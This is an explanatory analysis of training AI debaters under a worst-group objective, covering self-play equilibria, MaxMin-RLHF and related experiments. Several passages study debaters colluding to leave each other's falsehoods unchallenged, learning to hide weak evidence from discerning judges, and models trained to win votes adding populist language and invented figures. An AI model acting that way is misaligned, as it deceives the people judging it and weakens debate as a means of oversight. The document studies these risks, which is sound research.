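Sagawa and colleagues prove that their algorithm approaches the best possible worst-group loss, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T steps. The proof assumes that the loss is convex in the model's parameters, that the loss and its gradient are bounded, that the parameters stay within a bounded convex region, and that each group's data comes from a fixed distribution. The last assumption can hold when the debater trains against a fixed opponent, but not when it trains against a copy of itself that changes during training.

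The error bound also grows roughly in proportion to the number of groups. Soma and colleagues reduce it by a factor of about the square root of that number, and prove that no algorithm can beat their best version by more than a constant factor.

The guarantee applies to the average of the model's parameters over all training steps, not to the final model. The difference would matter if, for example, a stronger fixed opponent held common ground to a win rate of 0.42 in both groups while the majority and minority appeals kept their old win rates. Whatever the group weights, one of the appeals would then beat common ground. The majority appeal is the best reply when the small group's weight is below one half, and the minority appeal is best when it is above. Using either appeal pushes the weight back toward one half, so the debater keeps alternating. The final model uses one appeal or the other,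 so its win rate in one of the groups is only 0.30. A debater that chose between the two appeals at random would have a win rate of 0.45 in both groups.

The guarantee doesn't show how to build this mixed debater from neural networks, because averaging their parameters is not the same as choosing at random between the models. Its main assumption, that the loss is convex in the parameters, is also false for neural networks. Sagawa and colleagues tested the algorithm on neural networks anyway and report that it worked well.

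Cao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron*, note that most existing guarantees for DRO cover only convex problems. They prove one for a non-convex problem, learning a single artificial neuron, but the data must meet several conditions and the result is only guaranteed to be within a constant factor of the best possible. No existing proof comes close to covering a language model, so the case for using the procedure on debaters depends on experiments with other models.

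### A version for language-model reasoning

Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, use group weights when training language models on mathematics with GRPO. They group problems by difficulty. For each problem, they track how often at least one of eight attempts succeeds, and they use that rate to place the problem in one of ten bins, the lowest for rates below 10%. Problems move between bins as the model improves, but only after their rate crosses a boundary by some margin, so that noise doesn't keep moving them back and forth.

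Each bin's score is a running average of its recent losses, and its weight is the exponential of the score times a step size of 0.65. The algorithm multiplies the update from each problem by its bin's weight, up to a maximum of 15. Because the score is a running average, old results gradually stop affecting the weights, whereas in the four-step procedure they accumulate.

Panaganti and colleagues also correct for how often each bin appears. A bin with many easy problems can have a larger total loss than a bin with a few hard ones, so they use the mean loss per problem. They also divide by the bin's share of the batch to give rare, difficult bins more weight relative to common ones.

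They tested the method on three Qwen3 models and measured how often at least one of eight answers to a benchmark problem was correct.

| Model size | Ordinary GRPO | With group weights | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 50.7% | 55.7% | 9.7% |
| 4 billion | 56.3% | 63.7% | 13.1% |
| 8 billion | 62.0% | 67.6% | 9.0% |

These results cover whole benchmarks and come from each run's best checkpoint, so they don't directly measure accuracy in the worst group. In a smaller test on the MATH benchmark that did, worst-group accuracy was 33.9% with ordinary GRPO, 37.7% with a simpler group DRO method, and 39.6% with the corrected one.

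In separate runs, Panaganti and colleagues left the problem weights unchanged and varied the number of attempts per problem, keeping the average at four. The benchmark gains were about the same. Some of the benefit of group weights may therefore come from training less on problems the model has already solved, which is useful even to a trainer who cares only about average performance.

### What would have to change for judges

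Judge groups would need a different definition, based on labels that don't depend on the debater's results, such as answers to a survey before training. When a model learns to solve a difficult problem, the problem leaves the lowest accuracy bin, so progress empties that bin without raising its accuracy above 10%. Similarly, if a trainer sorted judges by how often they rejected the debater, there would be a losing group for as long as any judges kept rejecting the debater, and its members would keep changing. MaxMin-RLHF already groups people instead of problems. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) describes it as optimizing for the group with the lowest reward.

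The weights would also need a different signal. Panaganti and colleagues calculate each bin's loss from the GRPO objective, in which the adjusted rewards for each problem average to zero, however rarely the model solves it. Until the model moves away from the version that produced the samples, this loss reflects accuracy very weakly. Early in training, the weights favored problems that were easier than the typical one in the data. A debate trainer should instead use the group win rate itself, which already averages over both sides of each question.

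If win rates are the signal, the trainer should drop the division by group share, because it would give a small group extra weight merely for being small. The step size would also have to be larger, because if each weight is the exponential of 0.65 times a group's loss rate, a group where the debater always loses gets less than twice the weight of one where it always wins. GRPO's division by the standard deviation could also distort the weights, because it can boost lopsided judges, as it does under the expected-win objective.

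Even with these changes, a debate trainer shouldn't expect the same improvement in the average. A model can get better at hard mathematics problems without getting worse at easy ones, and the skills often carry over. But when judges disagree about values, a debater may be unable to do better with one group without doing worse with another. The best debater under the expected-win objective has the highest possible average by definition, so if training finds the best debater under each objective, switching to the worst-group objective cannot raise the average.

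## What the worst-group objective does to self-play

In self-play, the opponent changes whenever the debater does. This suits the expected-win objective but removes most of the pressure that the worst-group objective is supposed to apply. This follows from the definitions of the two objectives, and the running example illustrates it.

### The payoffs no longer add up to one

Suppose debater A has a win rate of w_g against debater B in group g. One debater wins whenever the other loses, so B's win rate in that group is 1 − w_g. Under the expected-win objective, their payoffs add up to

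Σ_g p_g · w_g + Σ_g p_g · (1 − w_g) = 1

Anything A gains, B loses, so the game is zero-sum. (Subtracting one half from each payoff makes the total exactly zero and changes nobody's incentives.)

Under the worst-group objective, A's payoff is its lowest group win rate. B does worst in the group where A does best, so B's payoff is 1 minus A's highest group win rate. The total is

min_g w_g + (1 − max_g w_g) = 1 − (max_g w_g − min_g w_g)

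The two debaters' payoffs sum to 1 only if A has the same win rate in every group. Otherwise, the sum falls short of 1 by the gap between A's highest and lowest win rates. For example, when the majority appeal meets common ground, it wins at rates of 0.60 and 0.30 in the two groups. Its payoff is therefore 0.30 and common ground's is 0.40, so the sum is 0.30 short of 1.

The table gives the worst-group payoff of the approach in each row.

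| Debater's approach | Against majority appeal | Against minority appeal | Against common ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority appeal | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Minority appeal | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Common ground | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

In every column, the highest payoff goes to the debater that copies its opponent.

### Every approach is stable against a copy

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Under the expected-win objective, the example has only one equilibrium. The majority appeal beats common ground by 0.54 to 0.46 and the minority appeal by 0.68 to 0.32, so both debaters end up using the majority appeal. Under the worst-group objective, the debaters are in equilibrium if both use the majority appeal, both use the minority appeal, or both argue from common ground.

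A debater facing its own copy has a win rate of 0.50 in every group. All the groups are tied for worst, so a change of strategy improves the worst-group win rate only if it raises the win rate in every group. Switching from the majority appeal to common ground would raise the debater's win rate from 0.50 to 0.70 in the small group but lower it to 0.40 in the large one. A partial switch doesn't help either. If the debater argued from common ground in a tenth of its debates, its win rate would be 0.52 in the small group and 0.49 in the large one, so its worst-group win rate would still fall below 0.50.

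If a debater D and its copy are in equilibrium under the expected-win objective, they are also in equilibrium under the worst-group objective. This holds when the expected-win payoff is the average of the group win rates under any weights q_g that add up to 1. In the expected-win equilibrium, no rival can average more than 0.50 against D. A rival's lowest group win rate can't exceed its weighted average, so no rival can get a worst-group payoff above 0.50 either. D already gets 0.50 against its copy, so neither can gain by switching to a different strategy.

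In the example, the equilibrium of the weighted game is the majority appeal when the small group's weight is below one third, common ground when it is between one third and two thirds, and the minority appeal when it is above two thirds. All three are worst-group equilibria, by the argument above.

The result applies only when a debater debates a copy of itself. When the small group's weight is exactly one third, the majority appeal and common ground tie, so the weighted game has an equilibrium in which each debater uses a different one. Under the worst-group objective, the same pair gets 0.30 and 0.40, and either debater would do better by copying the other.

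The converse also holds if debaters can mix approaches at random. Suppose no mixture gets a worst-group payoff above 0.50 against D. By the minimax theorem, there is a set of group weights for which the highest average payoff any mixture can get against D equals the highest worst-group payoff any mixture can get against D. No rival therefore averages more than 0.50 against D under those weights, so D is an equilibrium of that weighted game.

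Without mixing, this can fail. Suppose one rival wins 70% of its debates against D in the first group and 45% in the second, while another rival wins 45% in the first and 70% in the second. Neither has a worst-group win rate above 50%, so D looks stable. But a rival that used each strategy half the time would win 57.5% in both groups, and for any weighting of the groups, at least one of the two pure strategies averages 57.5% or more.

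The worst-group objective averages the results within each group and then takes the lowest average. A trainer could instead show every speech to judges from all the groups and reward it with its lowest result. Against common ground, a debater that mixes the majority and minority appeals equally scores 0.45 by the first method and 0.30 by the second. Ropke, Roijers and colleagues (2021), in *On Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games With Vectorial Payoffs*, show that the two methods can produce different equilibria, with none in common.

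The general theory treats each player's payoff as a list of numbers, here one win rate per group. *Online Scalarization in Vector-Valued Games* (2026) uses the term "weak Nash equilibrium" for a pair of strategies from which no player can improve every number on their list at once, and describes the weights as a way to select among such equilibria. There may be a great many of them. *Distribution-Valued Games* (2021) studies a closely related kind of equilibrium and gives examples in which the equilibria are spread widely instead of clustered around a few points. It therefore recommends that an algorithm looking for a specific equilibrium take the weights as an input. The worst-group objective thus leaves the trade-off between groups to be determined by something else in the training setup.

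### What the group weights do in self-play

Adaptive group weights, which are meant to find the right trade-off, change only when win rates differ between groups. In self-play every group's win rate is 0.50, so the weights keep their initial values.

The initial weights determine the outcome. If they started at the group shares, the trainer is in effect optimizing the expected-win objective. In the example, that leads to the majority appeal, even if the debater begins at common ground, which is a worst-group equilibrium. If the weights started equal, training leads to common ground instead.

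Noise could move the weights, but not in any useful direction, if the trainer estimates win rates from only one of the two copies. With 100 debates per group in each round, evenly split judges and a step size of 1, a typical random drift over 100 rounds would raise the small group's weight from 0.20 to about one third or lower it to about 0.11. Counting both copies' results removes this noise, because every debate then adds one win and one loss.

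Using an older copy of the debater as the opponent gives the group weights some information. If the debater drifted from common ground toward the majority appeal, it would start losing to the older copy in debates judged by the small group, and that group's weight would rise. Once the copy caught up, the win rates would return to 0.50. Because the weights respond only to recent losses, they can't correct neglect that was there from the start.

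### Changing the opponent

A fixed opponent turns the game back into an ordinary optimization problem, but the solution depends on the opponent. Whether the opponent argues from common ground or appeals to the majority, the best reply is to do the same. If the trainer uses the starting model as the fixed opponent, and that model already appeals to the majority, the worst-group objective gives the debater no reason to stop. This repair assumes that the trainer already has an opponent that argues in the desired way, or at least one that doesn't reward copying.

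Training against a varied set of opponents requires fewer assumptions. Against an equal mix of all three approaches, the majority and minority appeals each win 33% in their worst group, while common ground wins 53% in both groups. But the set has to include opponents that appeal to different groups. Irving and colleagues mention pools of opponents saved from different stages of training, which can sometimes prevent a debater from forgetting how to answer arguments it no longer meets. Such a pool would not help much here if all the earlier versions also appealed to the majority. When more than two thirds of a pool are majority appeals and the rest are common ground, the majority appeal is again the best of the three approaches.

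A trainer could also train a separate opponent to look for the debater's weakest group. Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues (2021), in *Preference learning along multiple criteria*, develop a version of this idea for choosing among options that people compare on several criteria, such as the comfort and speed of a self-driving car. An option that wins on every criterion may not exist, so they set a target for the scores and look for the mixture of options that stays closest to the target against its toughest opponent. One of their targets requires a score of at least 40% on each criterion. If the criteria are judge groups, common ground is the only approach or mixture in the example that meets this target against every opponent.

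Giving the two sides different goals restores a zero-sum game. The debater maximizes its lowest group win rate, and the opponent minimizes that rate by winning over whichever single group it can. The method assumes that the trainer has the resources to train a second model and can make it good enough to find real weaknesses. It also prepares the debater for the most divisive opponent available, which may be more pessimistic than the debater's eventual use requires.

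The last fix is to score each assigned side separately, so the worst case is a combination of a group and a side. If a group favors one answer 80% of the time, a debater facing a copy of itself wins 80% of the time on one side and 20% on the other. The win rates are no longer all tied, so the debater can gain by improving its weakest combination without improving everywhere.

Whether this helps a neglected group depends on which group has the strongest leanings. Suppose both copies use the majority appeal, the large group is evenly split, and the small group leans 80% to one answer. If one copy switches to common ground, its win rates might be 0.50 and 0.90 on the two sides before the small group and 0.40 on both sides before the large one. This raises its lowest win rate from 0.20 to 0.40, so it switches. Once the other copy does the same, the lowest win rate returns to 0.20, and a debater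 could raise its own to 0.30 by switching to the minority appeal. If the large group had the strong leaning instead, the pressure would favor that group.

Separate scoring doesn't make the game zero-sum either, because both debaters can do badly on their unpopular sides. It also rewards winning over a hostile group, even when that isn't desirable. On a factual question, the lowest score will often belong to a debater defending the false answer before the judges best at spotting it, so training would focus most on making that defense more convincing.

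### The argument that honesty wins

The case for debate rests on a claim by Irving and colleagues that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, they hope both debaters will tell the truth in every Nash equilibrium. The zero-sum payoff supports this argument by giving each debater a reason to expose the other's lies. Under the worst-group objective, a debater gains from exposing a lie only if doing so helps it with its own worst group of judges.

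Suppose two copies of a debater tell the same convenient falsehood. If one copy exposed it, its win rate would rise from 0.50 to 0.80 in the large group but fall to 0.45 in the small group, which likes the falsehood. The expected-win payoff would rise to 0.73, so a debater trained on that objective would expose the falsehood. Under the worst-group objective, the payoff would fall to 0.45, so the debater would leave the falsehood unchallenged even though only one group resists the correction.

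For the same reason, the worst-group objective protects honesty in debaters that are already honest. A lie that wins over the large group but loses a little support in the small one can displace an honest strategy under the expected-win objective, but not under the worst-group objective. Worst-group self-play therefore makes both honest and dishonest habits harder to dislodge, rather than favoring lying as such, so the outcome depends more on how the debater argued before training.

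*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) defines debate as a zero-sum game and uses the fact that all equilibria of such a game have the same value. Zero-sum equilibria are also interchangeable, so a strategy from one is safe against a strategy from another. This does not hold for worst-group equilibria. All three equilibria in the example have a payoff of 0.50, but if a majority-appeal debater from one training run met a minority-appeal debater from another, both would get 0.20.

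Kovařík and Carey warn that without zero-sum rewards, debaters gain an incentive to collude by not reporting each other's faults. That incentive is limited here because the debaters' payoffs can never total more than 1, and two copies of the same debater already reach that total. But debaters with different strategies share an interest in not dividing the judges, which could discourage needless provocation but also true and relevant points that one group dislikes.

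Zero-sum play doesn't guarantee the truth either. In Kovařík and Carey's simple model, each debater truthfully reveals one fact per round, and the judge updates correctly on what it hears. A debate with N rounds finds the right answer if the question depends on at most N facts, but if it depends on N + 1, the answer can be as wrong as possible. For instance, if a claim is true only when many conditions all hold, its defender must reveal every one of them, while the opponent only has to avoid revealing any.

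### Learning from verdicts

These arguments concern equilibria, which debaters may never reach. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* counts the wrong answers given while the debaters learn. A proposer names an answer and defends it, a responder attacks it, and neither knows in advance which arguments the judge will accept. The number of wrong answers is at most the sum of the two debaters' regrets (their avoidable losses).

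The proof relies on exactly one debater losing each round. If each debater's score came from its own worst group, both could lose. For example, if one group always sides with the proposer and another always sides with the responder, whatever they argue, both debaters lose every round. Neither could have avoided losing, so both have zero regret. But the proposer might be wrong every time, so the bound fails.

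The paper also shows how much the number of mistakes depends on the responder's willingness to object. In one example, the proposer keeps any answer that has not yet lost. If the responder always concedes, the proposer has a one in four chance of starting with a wrong answer that never gets corrected, so the expected number of mistakes is at least a quarter of the number of rounds. A responder that minimizes regret always objects, and the expected number of mistakes is then at most 1.5, however many rounds are played. A worst-group responder that keeps quiet to avoid offending one group could cause as many mistakes as one that always concedes.

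But opposition isn't always best. In another example, opposing debaters that minimize their worst-case regret can be wrong in half of all rounds, while cooperative debaters make at most one mistake. The opposing debaters can't avoid high worst-case regret on some difficult questions, so guessing at random on an easy one still counts as optimal. The cooperative debaters share the goal of finding the right answer. The worst-group objective instead gives debaters a shared interest in keeping the judges united.

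Wrong verdicts can stop even cooperative debaters from learning. Suppose a working judge's verdict matches the truth three quarters of the time. If a random third of the rounds always return the wrong verdict, the overall rate falls to one half, and the debaters can learn nothing from the verdicts, whatever strategy they use. Suppose the wrong verdicts come from a group that makes up 20% of the judges. Drawing judges at random would leave the rate at 60%, which is enough to learn from, but a trainer who raised the group's weight to one third would lower the rate to one half and remove the signal.

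## What happens to minority judge groups

A debater trained to maximize expected wins can neglect a small group of judges, and the worst-group objective is one remedy. The closest measurements of both the neglect and the remedy come from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way to fit language models to people's preferences. In RLHF, people compare pairs of responses, the trainer fits a reward model that predicts their choices, and the language model learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. If groups of people want different things, the trainer has to choose, as in debate, whether to maximize average satisfaction or the satisfaction of the least satisfied group.

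### How pooling leaves out a minority

Reward models usually assume that a person prefers response y₁ to response y₂ with probability

exp(r(y₁)) / (exp(r(y₁)) + exp(r(y₂)))

where r is the reward. This is the Bradley–Terry model. If the trainer pools comparisons from several groups, the best-fitting reward model predicts the average choice, with each group weighted by its share of the data. Suppose two thirds of the annotators always prefer a long answer and one third always prefer a short one. The long answer then gets a reward 0.69 higher than the short one. If the split were 10 to 1, the difference would be 2.30. The push toward long answers is weaker in the first case, but the minority loses in both.

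Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *MaxMin-RLHF*. They used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of annotators with different preferences, varied the ratio between the groups, and tested how well a single reward model trained on their pooled preferences predicted each group's choices.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
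| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 |

From 2:1 onward, the reward model predicted the minority's choices worse than random guessing, which would give 0.5. About three quarters of the total fall happened between 1:1 and 2:1. A group can lose its influence on a pooled reward model simply by being outnumbered on the questions where the groups disagree, even if it isn't tiny.

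### What the impossibility theorem assumes

Chakraborty and colleagues also prove what they call an impossibility result. It compares a model trained on the pooled reward with one trained on a single group's own reward, and puts a lower limit on how much that group loses. The first step of the proof is

‖φ* − φ_u‖ ≥ ε · (1 − η_u) / (4D)

Here φ* stands for the parameters of the pooled reward model, φ_u for those of group u's own reward model, η_u for the group's share of the feedback, and D for a limit on the size of the features that describe each response. ε measures how distinctive the group is, as the distance between group u's choices and those of a reference group, minus the largest distance between the reference group and any other group. The second step converts the gap in parameters into a minimum loss of reward, which is larger when the group is more distinctive or has a smaller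 share of the feedback.

The proof assumes unlimited data, choices that follow the Bradley–Terry model, and rewards that are linear in fixed features. It also assumes that one group is farther from the reference group than all the others, and "minority" refers to that group. A large group with unusual preferences could therefore be the minority. With only two groups, as in the experiments, each is equally far from the other, so only their shares distinguish them.

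The theorem compares each group's result with what the group could get from a model of its own. If two groups have different ideal models, no single model can match both, so the theorem does not show that max-min training avoids the problem. The case for max-min training therefore depends on how it distributes the losses, and on experiments.

### What max-min training changed

MaxMin-RLHF first fits a separate reward model for each group. If group membership is unknown, the algorithm assigns each annotator to the reward model that best predicts their choices, refits the models, and repeats. It then trains the language model with a KL penalty, using only the reward model of whichever group currently has the lowest average reward.

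Training only on the worst group never finds common ground in the running example, but it did in MaxMin-RLHF's first experiment, probably because the groups' preferences were compatible. GPT-2 wrote film reviews for a simulated population in which 80% preferred positive reviews and 20% preferred short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but wordy reviews, while max-min training produced positive, short ones.

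The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, and three datasets with two groups each. GPT-4 compared the trained model's answers with the starting model's according to each group's preferences. The table shows how often GPT-4 chose the trained model's answers.

| Dataset | Group | Pooled, 10:1 | Pooled, 1:1 | Max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Majority | 55.11% | 56.00% | 57.50% |
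| First | Minority | 45.08% | 51.97% | 60.00% |
| Second | Majority | 53.96% | 53.73% | 54.50% |
| Second | Minority | 45.98% | 54.00% | 56.00% |
| Third | Majority | 56.00% | 55.85% | 57.78% |
| Third | Minority | 45.00% | 52.62% | 55.56% |

After pooled training at 10:1, the minority was worse off than before training on all three datasets. Its win rate was 10 to 15 points higher with max-min training, and the majority's was slightly higher too.

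Comparing max-min with the 10:1 runs probably exaggerates its benefit. Chakraborty and colleagues give no ratio for the max-min results and describe the original annotators as evenly split, so the 1:1 runs may be the fairer baseline. Compared with those runs, the minority gained about 8, 2 and 3 points. With only 50 test prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points, so the smaller gains could easily be noise.

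The method also has a measurement problem. Adding the same number to all of one group's rewards leaves that group's predicted choices unchanged but can change which group has the lowest reward, so the choices alone aren't enough to identify the worst-off group. Debate avoids this problem because group win rates are all on the same scale.

### When the worst group is a large one

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method that trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a reward model. It minimizes the highest group loss, using adaptive group weights. The method shares its initials with the GRPO algorithm discussed earlier, but the two are unrelated.

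They tested it on survey questions about politics, religion, technology and other topics, with answers from people in Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. For each question and country, the small language model Gemma-2B had to rank the most common answer above another option chosen at random. Compared with the same kind of training without group weights, their method improved accuracy for the worst group and narrowed the gap between groups.

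The weights rose for two countries on which the model already did poorly before this stage of training. If Ramesh and colleagues numbered the countries in the order they list them, these were Egypt and Japan. Japan had the most data, with 712 questions, and China had the least, with 309. The worst groups would then be those whose opinions the model predicted least well, rather than those with the least data.

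Ramesh and colleagues ran synthetic experiments that separate group size from difficulty. When two groups had equal amounts of data but different preferences, weighting by group size had no effect, while adaptive weighting reduced the worst group's loss. When the groups differed only in size, weighting by size came closer to the performance of adaptive weighting. They expect adaptive weighting to have no significant advantage when groups are equal in size and difficulty.

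However, their method includes the group's identity in the prompt, so the model can give one answer for Egypt and another for Japan. Helping one country doesn't have to hurt the other. A debater that doesn't know which group its judge belongs to has to make the same speech to everyone, which makes conflicts between groups much harder to avoid.

### When the minority is very small

The max-min objective does not depend on group shares, but fitting a reward model still requires data from each group. Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the film-review experiment with smaller minorities and found that max-min training protected them less well. The minority had to make up about 20% of the data for its results to come close to the majority's.

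In a second version, the majority was set to prefer short reviews and the minority to prefer reviews that were mainly positive but also short. The minority's average score was 0.673 when it supplied 20% of the data, 0.647 at 10% and 0.590 at 1%. Max-min training with the true preferences, instead of estimated ones, reached 0.808. Most of the shortfall from 0.808 was already present at 20%, and it grew as the minority's share shrank.

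Mukherjee and colleagues attribute this to estimation error, because their bound on the error in a group's reward model depends on how many comparisons that group supplies. Their alternative, SharedRep-RLHF, learns a common set of features from all groups' comparisons, then fits separate weights on those features for each group. With a 1% minority, it raised the minority's score from 0.590 to 0.687.

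The results were less consistent on grade-school mathematics, where the majority wanted brief solutions and the minority wanted elaborate explanations. SharedRep-RLHF scored 0.288 for a 5% minority, compared with 0.137 for ordinary max-min training. But ordinary max-min training did better for minorities of 15% (0.317 to 0.277) and 20% (0.296 to 0.270). Using information from the majority may help most when the minority has supplied very little.

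A debate trainer who simulates a small judge group from a few examples could optimize the debater for a poor imitation of that group. Raising the group's weight would then only fit the debater more closely to the imitation. A trainer with enough real judges from the group can avoid this error by using their verdicts directly.

### What protection can cost everyone else

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to think that protecting the worst-off can make others worse off, although the majority's results in MaxMin-RLHF might suggest otherwise. The paper estimates the preferences of 2,387 real annotators over language-model responses, then calculates how each annotator would fare under several ways of combining those preferences. It measures each annotator's welfare relative to a model that chooses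 between responses at random.

Wojtowicz and colleagues found that some annotators did worse under pooled RLHF, and under a rule that maximized total welfare, than they would have with random choices. They tried requiring everyone's welfare to stay above a floor. Setting the floor as high as possible gives the max-min result. The floor limited the harm, but raising it lowered average welfare. Most of that drop was due to a small number of people whose preferences were hard to accommodate.

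Mathematically, a floor works much like adaptive group weights. The best model under the floors also maximizes a weighted sum of everyone's welfare, in which person n has weight w_n + η_n. Here w_n is the person's ordinary weight, and η_n can be positive only if the person's welfare is exactly at the floor.

Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated these results from fitted preferences and did not train a language model under each rule. They also assumed that 15 features capture what each annotator wants. The protection in their calculations applies to individuals, whereas a worst-group objective protects group averages, so a judge with unusual views could still do badly if the rest of the judge's group did well.

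### Persuading a group and serving it

In preference training, a high score in a group means the model gives that group what it prefers, whereas in debate, a high win rate means the debater persuaded the group's judges to choose the answer it was defending. Because the debater argues both sides of every question, some of its wins may come from talking judges out of answers they had good reason to favor.

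On questions with a known answer, we can separate persuasion from accuracy. Suppose a debater faces a fixed opponent before judges from one group. Let a be its win rate when it defends the right answer, and b its win rate when it defends the wrong one. Then

group win rate = (a + b) / 2

judge accuracy = (a + 1 − b) / 2

The judges are right when the debater wins with the right answer or loses with the wrong one. So the win rate depends on the sum of a and b, while accuracy depends on their difference. The invented numbers below show three changes that raise the win rate by the same amount.

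| What the debater improves | a | b | Group win rate | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Defense of right answers | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Defense of both | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Defense of wrong answers | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The worst-group objective concentrates training on the group of judges that most often sides with the debater's opponent. If those judges reject the debater because it ignores their concerns, training may lead it to address them. But if they reject it because they notice weak evidence that other judges miss, training may teach it to hide the weakness. Neither the worst-group objective nor the expected-win objective distinguishes between these changes, because the win rate could rise by the same amount in both cases.

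Neglect therefore has mixed effects on a minority. Under the expected-win objective, a small group may hear fewer arguments that start from its own values, but the debater also has less reason to learn how to manipulate it. With preference training, neglect has no such benefit, because the group gets less of what it wants.

Questions of value have no answer key, so a trainer would need other evidence that a group was well served, such as whether its judges stand by their verdicts after hearing more from the losing side.

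### Accuracy by group in actual debates

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested whether debate helps judges with different prior beliefs reach the right answer. They recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 skeptics to judge claims from a set of 121 that experts had checked against journal articles. In each debate, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds, and the judge could question them. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, a single GPT-4o adviser argued for an answer that was right about half the time. The debaters followed prompts and were not trained under the expected-win or worst-group objective.

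| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Skeptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Mainstream judges were 15.2 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. For skeptical judges the gap was 4.7 points, which was not statistically significant. Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups. The gaps differ mainly because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and skeptical judges more accurate. The difference between the two gaps was not significant either (p = 0.13).

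The consultancy sessions also show that a group can be easier to persuade but worse served. Rahman and colleagues report the session counts needed to calculate how often judges ended up agreeing with their adviser.

| Judges | Agreed with a right adviser | Agreed with a wrong adviser | Agreed overall | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 86% | 71% | 78% | 55.9% |
| Skeptical | 82% | 53% | 67% | 64.3% |

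The adviser had a higher win rate with mainstream judges, but those judges ended up less accurate. Applying the worst-group objective to this adviser would first train it to win over the skeptical judges, who were better at rejecting wrong answers. Some of that training might help it explain right answers, but the adviser had much more room to improve its win rate when it was wrong.

Mainstream judges were less likely to switch from a right answer to a wrong one when the debater faced an opponent. They did so in 8.6% of debate sessions, compared with 22.9% of consultancy sessions, which have no opponent. This protection depends on the opponent pointing out errors, which worst-group self-play can discourage.

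## Arguments for a mixed audience: what each objective rewards

A real speech combines premises, examples, tone and signals of group identity. A debater that doesn't know its judge's group has to choose all of these for the whole pool, though one that can recognize its judge could adapt the speech to that judge. Under the expected-win objective, a premise that divides the judges can still raise the debater's reward. Under the worst-group objective it usually doesn't, but the debater may replace it with either a better argument or a vaguer one.

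### When a divisive premise pays

Suppose a premise raises the debater's win rate by a in group A and lowers it by b in group B. Under the expected-win objective, adding the premise pays whenever

p_A · a > p_B · b

If the two groups make up 80% and 20% of the judges, tailoring an argument to the large group raises the expected win rate as long as the win rate in the small group falls by less than four times as much as it rises in the large group. The expected-win objective can also favor the small group, if its judges respond strongly enough to arguments tailored to them.

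The same calculation applies to identity cues, such as a jibe at a rival party or a phrase that only churchgoers use. These cues show judges whose side the speaker is on but give them no reason to accept the answer.

Offending a group also loses fewer votes when its members have already made up their minds, so a debater trained on expected wins has little reason to avoid insulting them if the insult pleases other judges.

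These predictions come from the formula. They don't show how often debaters learn to use divisive cues in real training, or whether such cues work better than good arguments.

### Training on what most of an audience prefers

In the nearest experiment, reported in *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to win over simulated audiences with sales pitches, campaign speeches and social media posts. For each speech, a model read a congressional candidate's biography and wrote one paragraph, with instructions to stay faithful to the biography. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 voters, who each read two speeches, wrote down their thoughts and chose one.

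El and Zou used two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, they kept whichever of two speeches most voters preferred and trained the model to produce it. In the text-feedback method, they also trained the model to predict what each voter had thought of the two speeches.

El and Zou tested the models on 1,024 new candidates and used GPT-4o to check the speeches for disinformation and populism. GPT-4o flagged a speech as disinformation if it contained a number or other quantitative claim that wasn't in the model's prompt, and as populist if it used charged language such as "take back" or "the system is broken." El and Zou then repeated the experiment with a second audience, describing each voter by age, sex, education level, income and type of home area instead of a short biography.

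The table shows the election results. The vote-share gain is how many percentage points above 50% the trained model scored against the untrained one. The other two columns give relative changes.

| Voters described by | Model and training | Vote-share gain | Populism | Disinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biography | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 2.4 | +12.5% | +22.3% |
| Biography | Qwen, text feedback | 3.0 | +11.9% | +26.8% |
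| Biography | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 4.2 | +6.2% | +26.2% |
| Biography | Llama, text feedback | 4.9 | +8.5% | +26.2% |
| Demographics | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 4.0 | +24.5% | −12.0% |
| Demographics | Qwen, text feedback | 4.9 | +21.7% | +7.9% |
| Demographics | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 5.5 | +14.3% | +2.0% |
| Demographics | Llama, text feedback | 7.1 | +16.8% | +2.0% |

With the biographical voters, the largest gain in votes (4.9 points), the largest rise in disinformation (26.8%) and the largest rise in populism (12.5%) came from three different runs. The relative changes also look larger than the absolute ones. In the run with the 26.8% rise, Qwen invented figures in 7.2% of its speeches instead of 5.7%, or about 16 more speeches out of 1,024. If we treat the two sets as independent samples, that difference is only about 1.4 standard errors.

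The evidence is stronger for populism, which rose in all eight runs. Disinformation rose in all four runs with biographical voters, but its average change with demographic voters was zero.

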